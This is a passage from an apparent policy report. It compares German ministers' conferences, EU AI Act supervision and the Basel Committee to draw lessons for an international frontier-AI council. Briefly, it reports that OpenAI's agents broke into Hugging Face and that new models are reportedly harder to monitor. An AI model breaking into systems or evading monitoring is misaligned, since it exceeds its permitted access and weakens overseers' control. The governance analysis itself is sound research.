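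On 6 September 2026 the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt and fell three seats short of a majority, so the state's next interior minister might belong to the party. Within weeks the interior ministers' conference adopted the 13-vote rule by written procedure, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Innenminister beschließen nicht mehr zwingend einstimmig* (2026) linked the change to the AfD. A spokesman told Deutschlandfunk that the aim was to keep the conference able to act. At first nobody published the resolution or its reasons, and Berliner Zeitung noted that the motive had not been officially confirmed. But Lower Saxony's interior minister, Daniela Behrens, had argued in 2025 that the conference must prevent an AfD minister from blocking important decisions.

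Scharpf expected governments to keep their vetoes because each might need its own later. The interior ministers gave theirs up before any AfD minister had joined the conference, when the prospect of an AfD veto began to look more dangerous than losing their own. taz reports that the conference has no written rules of procedure and that the old unanimity rule rested on practice, although Hegele and Behnke had written that every conference has standing orders. If changing the rule also required unanimity, an AfD minister could have blocked the change.

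Stefan Möller, an AfD member of the federal parliament, objected that the other parties simply rewrite the rules after losing elections. The timing partly supports his objection, but the new rule removes every Land's veto, and the premiers had already used the same rule for 22 years.

Saxony-Anhalt was due to chair the premiers' conference from October 2026, but its outgoing premier, Sven Schulze, gave up the chair two days after the election, citing uncertainty about the next government. All 16 premiers then agreed to leave Rhineland-Palatinate in the chair for another year, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Rheinland-Pfalz behält MPK-Vorsitz*. ZDFheute's *Ministerpräsidentenkonferenz* reports that Rhineland-Palatinate's premier denied that the aim was to exclude the AfD, which called the decision undemocratic. The chair cannot overrule anyone but can choose topics, steer negotiations and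 speak for the Länder in public, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Rheinland-Pfalz behält Vorsitz der Ministerpräsidentenkonferenz*.

A rotating chair thus works only as long as members can accept whoever is next. In an AI council with both the United States and China, this problem would arise in the first rotation, and neither government would be likely to give up its turn as Schulze did. The interior ministers' reform would also help less, since a great power could probably find the three allies needed to block a decision.

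### Binding standards by majority

A Land that loses a vote in most conferences can ignore the result. It cannot do so in the IT Planning Council, where the federal government and the Länder coordinate their computer systems, at least when the council sets technical standards. They founded it under a special article of the constitution with the *IT-Staatsvertrag* (2009), a treaty among all 17 governments. The council can adopt standards for exchanging data and for IT security if two conditions hold:

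- the federal government agrees;
- at least 11 Länder agree, and together they carry two thirds of the Länder's funding shares, which depend on tax revenue and population.

Every member, including those that voted against the standard, must then apply it by a deadline the council sets. Any six Länder can block a standard, and fewer can if they together pay more than a third of the shares. The federal government can block it alone. These rules protect the governments that pay the most without giving every small Land a veto.

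The Länder accepted majority rule here because the subject was narrow. The council may set a binding standard only where governments need one to exchange data with each other or to deal uniformly with citizens and businesses. Under the rules of procedure that the IT-Planungsrat (2026) adopted in June, other decisions can bind only the governments that voted for them. Amending the treaty requires every member's consent, but a member can leave on two years' notice.

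Under the treaty, before the council votes on a binding standard, the federal government or any three Länder can ask an independent body to check whether the standard is needed, technically sound and free of contradictions. That body may consult people from business and science, and the council can depart from its findings. An AI council could use a similar check on a test proposed by a developer. It would be riskier to copy the treaty's rule that the council should look first to standards that already exist in the market. That rule is sensible for file formats, but for frontier AI the existing market standards would often be the developers' own tests.

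The 2026 rules let the federal government or three Länder demand a special session in an unforeseen emergency of national importance, and the council can decide immediately. However, any member can declare that its cabinet must first consider the matter, which moves the decision to a written vote with a four-week deadline. Even in a federation with a single legal order, ministers are reluctant to let their representatives commit them at short notice. For an AI council to respond quickly to a dangerous model, its members would need to agree on the response beforehand, because their representatives would also have to consult their governments.

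### The joint programmes of 1969 and the debt brake

German cooperation has worked worst when governments also had to share out money. In 1969 a constitutional reform committed the federal government and the then 11 Länder to plan or pay for many things together, including university buildings, farm modernisation and aid for poor regions. The public had come to doubt that the Länder could manage such tasks alone. Scharpf and his colleagues studied the results of these programmes.

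The plan for schools failed outright. Progressive and conservative Länder fought over educational philosophy, and successive drafts became weaker as officials looked for a version that enough premiers would sign. Meanwhile, public enthusiasm and money ran out, and the governments abandoned the plan in 1982. Approval required only nine of the 11 premiers (82%, almost the same proportion as 13 of 16), but the qualified majority rule did not help because the opponents formed a bloc.

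The hospital programme did produce decisions, but they were expensive. It paid the full cost of new buildings and equipment, while health insurance covered running costs, so hospitals had a strong incentive to expand. Each Land's share of the federal money depended on its population, and no Land wanted to give up its share. Germany ended up with too many hospital beds. In agriculture, the ministers' own evaluation group found that subsidies favoured the large farms of the north over poorer small farms in the south, but the governments could not agree to redirect the money.

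Aid for poor regions began well, with the governments agreeing on economic criteria and using econometric analysis to choose which areas to help. After the recession of 1974, some old industrial regions had worse unemployment than the rural areas on the list, but the areas already receiving aid would not give it up. The federal government had to pay for separate programmes for regions that depended on cars, steel or shipbuilding. An AI council's common test could likewise become hard to change once some members benefit from it.

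Joint programmes grew from 6.8% of federal spending in 1970 to 11.2% in 1977, then fell to 7.4% by 1983 as governments lost faith in them. Officials had sought near-unanimity even where the law allowed a majority. Ministries in the same field wanted to present a united front to finance ministers and parliaments, and the Länder did not want the federal government to play them off against one another. The habit persists to some extent. In 2025, according to its minutes, members of the IT-Planungsrat unanimously adopted a plan for managing their projects, although a majority would have been enough.

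In 2009 the federal government and the Länder agreed on the debt brake, a constitutional limit on public deficits that was more painful than anything in the joint programmes. In *Intergovernmental Councils and the Stability of Federal Systems*, Schnabel treats it as a success because both levels of government helped design it and shared the loss of freedom. When Schnabel wrote in 2019, every Land except Saarland had put deficit and debt limits into its own legislation. The agreed text showed some signs of lowest-common-denominator compromise, but it still addressed the main problem.

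The ministers' conferences can claim only part of the credit for the debt brake. It was handled by a special reform commission and the Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber that represents the state governments. The premiers and finance ministers contributed positions they had already agreed among themselves. There was also strong outside pressure, because Germany had borrowed heavily during the financial crisis, the Constitutional Court was pressing for change, and the main parties agreed that something had to be done. Amending the constitution takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so no single state could block the reform to get a better deal. The debt brake is therefore good evidence that a crisis, a court and a majority rule can together produce reform, but weaker evidence that ministers can do so by consensus.

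### Who calls the meetings

Schnabel compared the debt brake with reforms in Switzerland, Canada and Australia and identified three conditions under which a council can get governments to find joint solutions and keep to them.

First, a council must be able to handle politically sensitive issues. Ministers have to attend in person, because officials standing in for them lack the authority to settle anything controversial. Ministers should also decide face to face instead of by circulating papers. Second, the council needs regular meetings, committees and working groups, so that every government can influence successive drafts. Governments also lose more by leaving a well-established council. Third, the central government must not control the agenda, so the chair should rotate and the secretariat should be independent.

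Canada's councils satisfied only the first condition when the governments negotiated an agreement on social policy in 1999. The governments held few meetings on it and had no committees or secretariat to prepare drafts. The federal government chose when to meet and what to discuss, and mostly wanted the provinces to endorse its proposals. The provinces met among themselves to agree on a joint position, but those meetings were too loosely organised to give them much leverage.

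Australia's main council at the time was better organised. It discussed the 2008 reform of federal payments to the states in several meetings and working groups, and the states found the result acceptable. But the federal government chaired the council, housed its secretariat and called meetings when it chose. In both countries the federal government signed an agreement and later failed to comply with it. Schnabel adds that both governments have almost unlimited power to spend, so fairer procedures alone might not have restrained them.

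The third condition matters most for frontier AI. The governments with the most expertise, computing power and access to developers would be the natural choice to host a secretariat and write the first drafts. Members without developers would then be in the position of the Canadian provinces. An independent secretariat with its own technical staff could reduce this imbalance, but it would still depend on the same few governments for access to the models.

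The German evidence qualifies Schnabel's point about written votes. The interior ministers made the most sensitive change to their rules in 70 years by written vote. But they had been discussing the question since at least their autumn 2025 conference, so the vote may only have settled a matter they had already talked through in person.

### Parliaments and the pandemic meetings

State parliaments have little say in what the German conferences decide. Hegele and Behnke explain that the parliaments have no formal part in a resolution that ministers can carry out by ordinance or administrative order. Parliaments vote only when a resolution requires a law or a formal treaty between the Länder, and even then they rarely reject it. A rejection could undo a compromise among 16 governments, and the majority in each parliament supports the government that helped negotiate it.

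Information also reaches state parliaments late. The premiers met among themselves on 4 December 2025, the same day they adopted the modernisation agenda with the chancellor. Schleswig-Holstein's government sent the 50-page minutes to its parliament on 22 December (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, *Ergebnisprotokoll der Konferenz der Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder*, 2025).

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the premiers used this way of governing to set rules for everyday life. In March 2020 they agreed to restrict contact between people throughout the country, and that October to close restaurants, theatres and gyms. The Länder put the decisions into force by ordinance. In March 2021, after a meeting that lasted most of the night, the leaders announced an extended shutdown over Easter. Merkel withdrew it a day later and apologised.

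Critics objected that a body not mentioned in the constitution was restricting basic rights while parliaments watched. In October 2020, Wolfgang Schäuble, the president of the federal parliament, called for it to play a larger part. The meetings also had a reasonable defence, since the virus crossed state borders faster than 16 parliaments could legislate, a federal law granted the power to issue ordinances, and each premier answered to an elected parliament at home. Decades earlier, Scharpf had called the general complaint partly trivial, because any bargaining between governments takes some control away from parliaments, which can ratify or reject a result but seldom steer the talks.

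Parliament regained some influence in November 2020 by passing a law that listed the permissible measures and required the Länder to justify and time-limit their ordinances. Parliaments could set similar limits for an AI council by deciding beforehand what their ministers may agree to and what must come back for a vote. Voters can also reject an agreement afterwards in a referendum. According to Schnabel, the Swiss did this in 2017 with a tax reform that their federal and cantonal governments had negotiated together, and the governments had to design a new one.

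During the pandemic, the chancellor and premiers also agreed on a threshold without making it binding. In early March 2021 they decided that the Länder would reimpose restrictions wherever weekly infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 people, but several Länder did not apply this "emergency brake" consistently once infections rose. In April the federal parliament wrote the threshold into law, so that restrictions began automatically after three days above it. The premiers had the same published infection figures and still disagreed about whether to act. AI test results will often be harder to interpret than infection figures, and if council members ignored an agreed threshold, there would be no world parliament to make it law.

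### What other countries would lack

Sovereign states have no legislature above them, which is the largest difference between them and the Länder. The Länder have a reason to agree because the federal government may otherwise act for them, whereas sovereign states that fail to agree on AI carry on as before.

The Constitutional Court also helped push governments towards the debt brake. But it can entrench vetoes too, and Scharpf notes that it wrote unanimity into law for some of the joint programmes. The IT Planning Council's standards likewise have a legal basis, in the constitution and in a treaty that became German law. International law also has courts, but the United States and China would have to consent to their jurisdiction over AI, which is very unlikely.

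The Länder use the Bundesrat, whose approval almost 40% of federal laws need, to fight with the federal government over legislation. Hegele and Behnke give this as one reason why ministers can devote the conferences to information and coordination. A council on frontier AI would have no second forum of this kind, so it would have to handle disputes over power and commercial advantage alongside the technical work.

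Richer Länder share revenue with poorer ones, and a funding formula spreads the cost of joint bodies, so a small Land can carry out a common standard that it could not have paid for alone. Countries without AI expertise would need similar help to test models or investigate incidents, but an international council would have to raise the money from voluntary contributions. With a modest budget, the council would at least avoid the kind of waste seen in the hospital programme.

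Germany's parties also connect governments that might otherwise distrust one another. A Social Democratic minister in one Land meets Social Democratic colleagues from the others before every conference, and may govern at home with a party from the opposing camp. In September 2026, the interior ministers abandoned their consensus rule after 72 years because of one probable newcomer from outside this circle, which suggests how much the rule depended on these ties. On an AI council, the United States and China would each be such an outsider to the other, and neither would join if the other members could outvote it on anything important.

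## Supervision of the AI Act in the European Union and Germany

The 27 members of the European Union are sovereign states, but they share a legislature, a court and an executive, the European Commission. They are also bound by the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act set up the AI Board, an intergovernmental council on which every member state has a seat. EU lawmakers gave the Board only an advisory role and gave the Commission the power to supervise the most capable models.

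### Who supervises what

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most other AI systems in their territory, such as software that sorts job applications, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's institutions, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the AI Office also supervises AI systems whose supplier developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT.

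Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can change this threshold unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority of the member governments objects, so no single government can block a change.

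If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then demand changes, restrict the model or have the company withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the Board can and cannot do

Under Article 65 of the Act, each member state appoints one representative to the Board for three years, renewable once. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The representatives need a two-thirds majority, or 18 of 27, to adopt the Board's rules of procedure, which set how it votes on other matters. A representative chairs the meetings, but the AI Office prepares the agenda and provides the secretariat. By Schnabel's standard for federal councils, the AI Office's role is a weakness because it gives the central executive influence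 over what the members discuss.

Under Article 66, the Board helps national authorities coordinate, shares expertise among them, works towards similar administrative practice, and gives opinions on guidelines, standards and codes of practice. It cannot open an investigation, withdraw a model or fine a developer. The AI Office has to consult the Board before evaluating a model, but does not have to follow its advice.

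The Board also does not settle disputes between national authorities. When one country restricts an AI system, the others and the Commission usually have three months to object. If nobody objects, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries have to act as well. If somebody does, the Commission decides, normally within six months. An international council could also treat silence as consent, but it would have no Commission to rule on objections.

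EU lawmakers could have given the Board more power. The European Data Protection Board, a similar council of national privacy regulators, settles some disputes between its members by a binding two-thirds vote, or by a simple majority if that fails. For general-purpose models, the AI Act's preamble justifies central supervision as a way to make the best use of expertise at EU level. This is a good reason, because a model is the same product in all 27 countries and few people can test one. Separate national authorities would compete for the same specialists and might still reach different results. Central supervision also makes it harder for a government to shield a developer based in its own country, which would be easy if the Board had to agree by consensus.

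The disadvantage is that outsiders have a single target to pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission also negotiates trade for the whole Union, so it has to weigh a fine for an American AI developer against the tariffs that might follow. Washington would have found it harder to pressure 27 separate authorities at once, though perhaps easier to divide them.

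### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model developers began to apply on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts (Verdict, *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month, on 29 August according to Mondaq and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU. One set of questions, about safety, security and external evaluations, went to some of the world's most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published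 detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

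The Commission sent its questions quickly, within a month, but had taken no further public step by late November. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups urged EU leaders to support the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding obligations rest on the developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. A unit of 36 people will struggle to do that for every leading model. The AI Office therefore depends on the companies, but this is not yet capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since nobody has shown that the companies turned its decisions in their favour.

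Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act. Suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or policing, originally had to comply from August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus extended the deadline to 2 December 2027 for most of them, and to 2 August 2028 for makers of regulated products that contain such systems. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

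The postponement is an example of a majority relaxing a strict default. If the governments and the European Parliament had failed to agree, the high-risk rules would have applied in August as planned. But the governments pass such laws by qualified majority, so no single government could have blocked the delay. A council that writes a strict default into its founding agreement would also have to decide how many members must agree to relax it.

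### A council that mostly exchanges information

The Board held ten meetings between September 2024 and November 2026, about one every three months, according to the European Commission. Attendance seems good, since the minutes of the third meeting, the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), list 26 of the 27 member states. But the full Board did not meet between 11 June and 17 September 2026. During that period, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and the Commission's new powers took effect. The AI Office could send its questions in August without waiting for a meeting.

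At the tenth meeting, members compared their experiences of market surveillance and prohibited practices, and heard about industrial uses of AI and road tests of autonomous vehicles. These discussions are useful to authorities that are new to the subject, but they have little to do with frontier models.

The members also took at least a year to settle how to choose the Board's chair. The chair had rotated among the member states, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's AI regulatory body set to retain rotating leadership model until mid-2026*, reported that they had failed to agree on a plan to elect one instead. They did not endorse an elected chair with a two-year term until November 2026. No government could veto this change, so a council can be slow even when no member can block a decision.

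### Germany's law arrives a year late

Each member state had to name its national authorities by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline. *The AI Act in Germany*, by Monsees and Fuß, attributes this partly to a change of government. A proposal from December 2024 lapsed when the old parliament's term ended, and the new government did not present its own until September 2025. The bill was still in the legislature in late May 2026.

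The Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed the AI law on 11 June 2026 with the votes of the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats (heise online, *Bundestag passes AI law*). Two weeks later, the Bundesrat's digital committee recommended sending it to mediation for a fundamental revision (Bundesrat, *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, 2026). The full Bundesrat decided against mediation on 10 July (Bundesrat, 2026). Lower Saxony abstained (Niedersachsen, 2026), which has the same effect as voting no because a motion needs a majority of all votes. Mediation would probably have delayed the law beyond 2 August, when enforcement was due to begin.

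Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (KI-MIG), appeared in the federal gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, on 28 July 2026. It makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy and telecommunications, the main supervisor, though with many exceptions.

| Where someone supplies or uses AI | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Most businesses | Federal Network Agency |
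| Medical devices, toys and some other regulated products | The authorities already responsible for those products, some of them in the Länder |
| Financial services | Mainly BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| High-risk uses in policing, border control, courts and elections | An independent chamber within the Federal Network Agency |
| Public bodies of the Länder | Authorities that each Land chooses |
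| Journalism and advertising by media companies | Authorities that each Land chooses |

Nobody may give the chamber instructions, and it reports to the Bundestag every year. But its three members are the president and vice-presidents of the Federal Network Agency. The Left party doubted that the chamber was independent enough to comply with EU law, and the Bundesrat asked whether data protection authorities should be involved. The federal government replied that it had examined the question and that the chamber complied.

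Federal tax offices have a more generous exception. If the Federal Network Agency suspects one of breaking the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can take enforcement action. If the two do not agree by a deadline, the case passes to the ministry. The finance ministry can therefore take over a case against its own tax offices by withholding its agreement. Authorities cannot fine public bodies.

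### The Länder ask for federal supervision

Monsees and Fuß report that several Länder and data protection authorities resisted earlier plans for stronger centralisation, arguing that federal supervision of AI in state policing and justice would infringe the autonomy of the Länder. The government's bill therefore left each Land to supervise its own public bodies.

In March 2026 the Bundesrat instead called for central supervision across the country, for example through a treaty between the federal government and the Länder (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). It feared that separate authorities would interpret the AI Act differently and check the same systems several times, although specialists were already scarce. The Bundesrat decides by majority, so the Länder that had objected earlier may not have changed their minds.

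Money probably played a part. The federal government estimated that the law would cost the Länder and municipalities €33.1 million a year, plus a one-off €28,000. The Bundesrat called the one-off figure unrealistic and wanted the federal government to pay, but the government refused.

The federal government also turned down the extra power. It said the constitution forbids mixed administration, so a federal agency cannot make binding decisions for a Land's authority. The new coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency can therefore advise the Länder but not overrule them.

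Yet in their modernisation agenda of December 2025, the chancellor and the sixteen state premiers had agreed to pool such work and had named the AI Act as a suitable case. They had not first established whether the constitution allowed this. The Bundesrat cited the agenda against the bill, without success.

### Could coordination prevent 16 interpretations?

Euro Security's *AI Regulation* (2026), an unsigned comment in a trade publication, warned that the law might produce "16 different interpretations" and demanded that the Federal Network Agency be able to issue binding guidelines. Monsees and Fuß would keep the division of powers but give the coordination centre a clearer mandate to publish uniform guidance.

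The Bundestag moved some way towards the second position. Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) explains that its amendments let the centre offer training and recommend how to check AI systems without being asked. The amendments also provide for a committee in which federal and state authorities discuss actual cases. Neither the recommendations nor the committee's discussions are binding.

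The warning about 16 interpretations is exaggerated for most companies, because they deal with a federal authority. The risk is greatest for the Länder's own public bodies, but it also exists for the media and some products. Even there, every authority applies the same EU text, and courts can correct a wrong reading, though that may take years.

Tax software is a harder case because one Land develops a program for all 16, and each Land's authority could then have to assess it. The Bundesrat proposed that the authority in the developing Land should check the program once, on behalf of all the Länder. The federal government promised to consider this, but the final law contains no such rule. Advice from the coordination centre may be enough if the authorities merely lack expertise, but not if they have the expertise and still disagree.

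Like the tax program, a frontier model is the same everywhere, and few authorities can assess it. This favours a single assessment, which need not come from a central authority. Members of an international council could agree that each country tests the models of developers based there and that the others accept the results. The Länder could accept such an arrangement fairly easily because they are developing the software for one another, but governments on an AI council would have to trust a tester whose own government might want the developer to succeed.

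Germany will not know soon whether its arrangement works, because most of the high-risk rules that the authorities are supposed to interpret apply only from December 2027. The federal government must carry out a first evaluation within 18 months of the law taking effect, by about the beginning of 2028.

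## The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision

Bank supervisors on the Basel Committee have met in the Swiss city of Basel since 1975 and agreed on rules that most large international banks now follow. The committee includes American and Chinese regulators and decides by consensus. No higher authority can settle disputes between these supervisors, whereas the European Commission decides when EU authorities disagree about restricting an AI system.

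### Standards without legal force

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten wealthy countries set up the Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the West German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets abroad. The Committee has since grown to 45 central banks and supervisory authorities from 28 jurisdictions, according to its own history.

The Basel Committee's *Charter* states that the Committee's decisions have no legal force. A standard takes effect only when members write it into national law or regulation, which the Committee expects them to do by a set deadline. The standards are minimums, so members may set stricter rules. The Committee weighs a country's importance to international financial stability before admitting it, which keeps most countries out.

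Experts from the member institutions draft a standard in working groups. The Committee must then publish the draft for comment, normally for 90 days. The Committee usually meets three times a year, and each representative should be senior enough to commit their institution. Major decisions go to the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, which oversees the Committee and appoints its chair. The secretariat consists mostly of staff on loan from members. An AI council could borrow testers from its members in the same way, although they would come mainly from the few governments that have them.

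In 2012 the governors approved a programme of peer review, in which the Committee compares each member's rules with the agreed standard and publishes the result. By 2016 it had reviewed every member's main capital rules, and many members had corrected theirs during the process. But reviewers cannot punish members. In December 2014 they graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, and the EU still kept its lower capital requirements for loans to small firms.

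Many countries without a seat also apply the standards. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) gives the example of Iran, whose central bank governor hoped that international standards would reassure foreign lenders and help Iranian banks deal with them again. A small council can therefore spread its rules well beyond its members if foreign partners reward compliance, but most of the countries that apply the rules will have had no say in them.

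### From Basel I to Basel III

A capital requirement makes a bank fund a minimum share of its lending with its own capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. Under the 1988 rule, a $100 loan to a company needed $8 of capital. This money absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks often want to hold less of it because borrowing is cheaper, partly for tax reasons and partly because lenders expect governments to rescue large banks.

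The 1988 agreement, known as Basel I, multiplied each asset A by a weight w for its risk:

capital ÷ (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …) ≥ 8%

Loans to companies had a weight of 100% and government bonds a weight of zero. A bank with $100 million of each therefore needed $8 million of capital.

The Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s had made supervisors worry that large banks held too little capital. Lall (2012) points out in *From failure to failure* that American regulators also wanted to protect their banks from Japanese competitors. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a capital standard of their own. Without a wider agreement, the other members would have to deal with a rule for the large New York and London markets that they had not written. Consensus followed, with the Committee publishing a draft that December and the governors approving it in July 1988.

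Basel I raised capital levels, but banks found ways around it. An overdraft for a private customer required as much capital as a loan to a large, safe company, so a bank could earn more by making the riskier loan. Banks also moved loans off their balance sheets by packaging them into securities. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the Committee decided to replace the agreement, and one stated aim was to at least maintain the overall level of capital.

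The Committee published Basel II in June 2004, after almost six years of work. The accord let the largest banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models. An official American impact study found that minimum capital at banks using the models would fall by 15.5% on average, contrary to the Committee's aim. Lall blames this on the early influence of large banks, and argues that the same factors later held back Basel III.

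The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and two years later the governors announced Basel III, which required banks to hold much more capital, of better quality, and enough cash to survive a month of stress. It also added a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with all of its assets, regardless of how risky they seem. Regulators had not fully applied Basel II when the crisis came, so its rules can explain only part of the damage. However, the Committee had allowed banks to use their own models for trading risks since 1996, and those models badly underestimated extreme losses.

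The last part of Basel III took until 2017, when the sense of emergency had faded. American and European members had disagreed over how far to restrict banks' models, and they settled on an "output floor". A bank that uses its own models must now count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it then needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4.8 billion.

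### What regulatory networks do well

Anne-Marie Slaughter has argued since the 1990s that networks of regulators are fast, expert and flexible. Officials who do the same job in different countries can deal with one another directly, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty, and can revise a standard when markets change. Each official still answers to their own government, so there is no need for a world regulator.

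In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a legal scholar at the University of Virginia, draws the opposite conclusion from that last point. He argues that regulators who answer to a national government will defend national interests, including those of their own banks. He accepts that networks can solve problems in which everyone gains from following the same rule, but he expects them to fail when a rule would burden some members much more than others, or when members gain by quietly breaking it, because a network cannot enforce its rules.

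The Committee's early history fits Verdier's distinction quite well. In 1975, the year it first met, it agreed on which country should supervise a bank's foreign branches. Every supervisor gained from knowing who was responsible. It took until 1988 to agree on capital requirements, which affect how well one country's banks can compete with another's. Verdier (2013) also notes that regulators wrote detailed rules for bank capital but for a long time made negligible progress on insurance, hedge funds and credit rating agencies.

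But Basel I is also evidence that a network can succeed despite conflicting interests. By September 1993, all the large international banks of the Group of Ten met the minimum. Two members helped the network because foreign banks could hardly avoid their markets. Slaughter's claim about speed holds better for sharing information than for setting standards, since Basel II took six years.

A shared form for reporting frontier AI incidents would resemble the 1975 agreement on foreign branches. A threshold that would delay some countries' models but not others' is closer to a capital standard, and regulators would probably struggle to agree on one without outside pressure.

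### Agreed in 2017, still incomplete in 2026

Members were supposed to apply the final part of Basel III from 1 January 2023, with a longer transition for some elements. By the end of September 2025, the new rules on credit risk and the output floor were in force in about 80% of member jurisdictions, according to the Basel Committee. The new rules on market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets such as shares and bonds, were in force in nearly 40%. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported in March that about 75% of members had applied the outstanding standards or soon would.

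The United States was still writing its rules in early December 2026. In 2023 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had led a plan to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 20%. Banks opposed it and got Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press for changes, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in October. The plan that replaced it in March 2026 would cut the requirements by about 4.8%. It set no date for banks to comply, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

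A cut does not necessarily break the Basel agreement. According to *Basel III*, by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, critics thought the old American rules went well beyond the Basel minimum. The Committee plans to publish reviews of the United States and the EU in 2027 and in 2029, six years after the original deadline. Together, the reviews will cover the leverage ratio and the new risk weights.

The EU has applied everything except the market risk rules since January 2025. It postponed those twice, by a year each time, because other jurisdictions had made too little progress. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* announced a further measure for 2027 to 2029. Unless the European Parliament or member governments objected, it would offset the extra capital required of banks that the new rules put at a disadvantage. EU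 officials wanted to see how the United States and Britain would apply the same standard, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*.

The Commission also wants to change the rules permanently so that European banks can compete with American ones, Wilkes reported in May (*European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, 2026). It was still settling the details on 3 December (Wilkes, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

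All the Committee's members agreed to the market risk standard, but several then waited for the others to implement it first. Qualified majority voting on the Committee would not have prevented the delay, because it arose in national lawmaking. An AI council could reduce this risk by letting a standard take effect everywhere on the day that a minimum number of members, including those with the largest developers, had passed the necessary laws. No government would then have to go first, but the members with the largest developers would have a veto over the starting date.

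Still, most members have applied most of a demanding standard that nobody could force on them, partly because they have dealt with one another for decades and expect to continue.

### How far the banks wrote their own rules

Lall argues that large international banks captured Basel II. He draws on Committee documents, press releases and interviews, and compares the Committee's first proposals with both the bank lobbies' requests and the final text.

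The decision to let banks use their own credit models is Lall's main example. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large banks, had been asking for this since 1997. Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and two at the Federal Reserve found that large American banks' rating systems were less advanced than people had assumed. The Committee's first draft, in 1999, devoted only a few paragraphs to the idea. By the middle of 2000 every member supported it, and the 2001 draft set it out in detail.

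Other provisions changed in the same direction. In September 2001 the Committee dropped a proposed capital charge for credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, after the derivatives industry lobbied against it. A former Committee member told Lall that the industry had convinced them and that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks."

Lall attributes the banks' success mainly to timing. The IIF had personal ties to the Committee, since a former Committee chair had helped to found the IIF, and it set up a group to advise on Basel II before negotiations began. Small banks learned how far the plan had gone only when they read the 2001 draft. By then supervisors were under pressure to finish, and large banks had spent heavily on new systems. When five developing countries protested in 2002, the Committee's chair accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

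Kevin Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, studied the same negotiations using archives and interviews with participants, and found less influence. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), made a broader comparison of lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. It used case histories, statistical regression and a method for identifying combinations of conditions behind success. Young found several important cases in which lobbyists changed the agreement, but no single condition was enough for success, and conflict among businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded.

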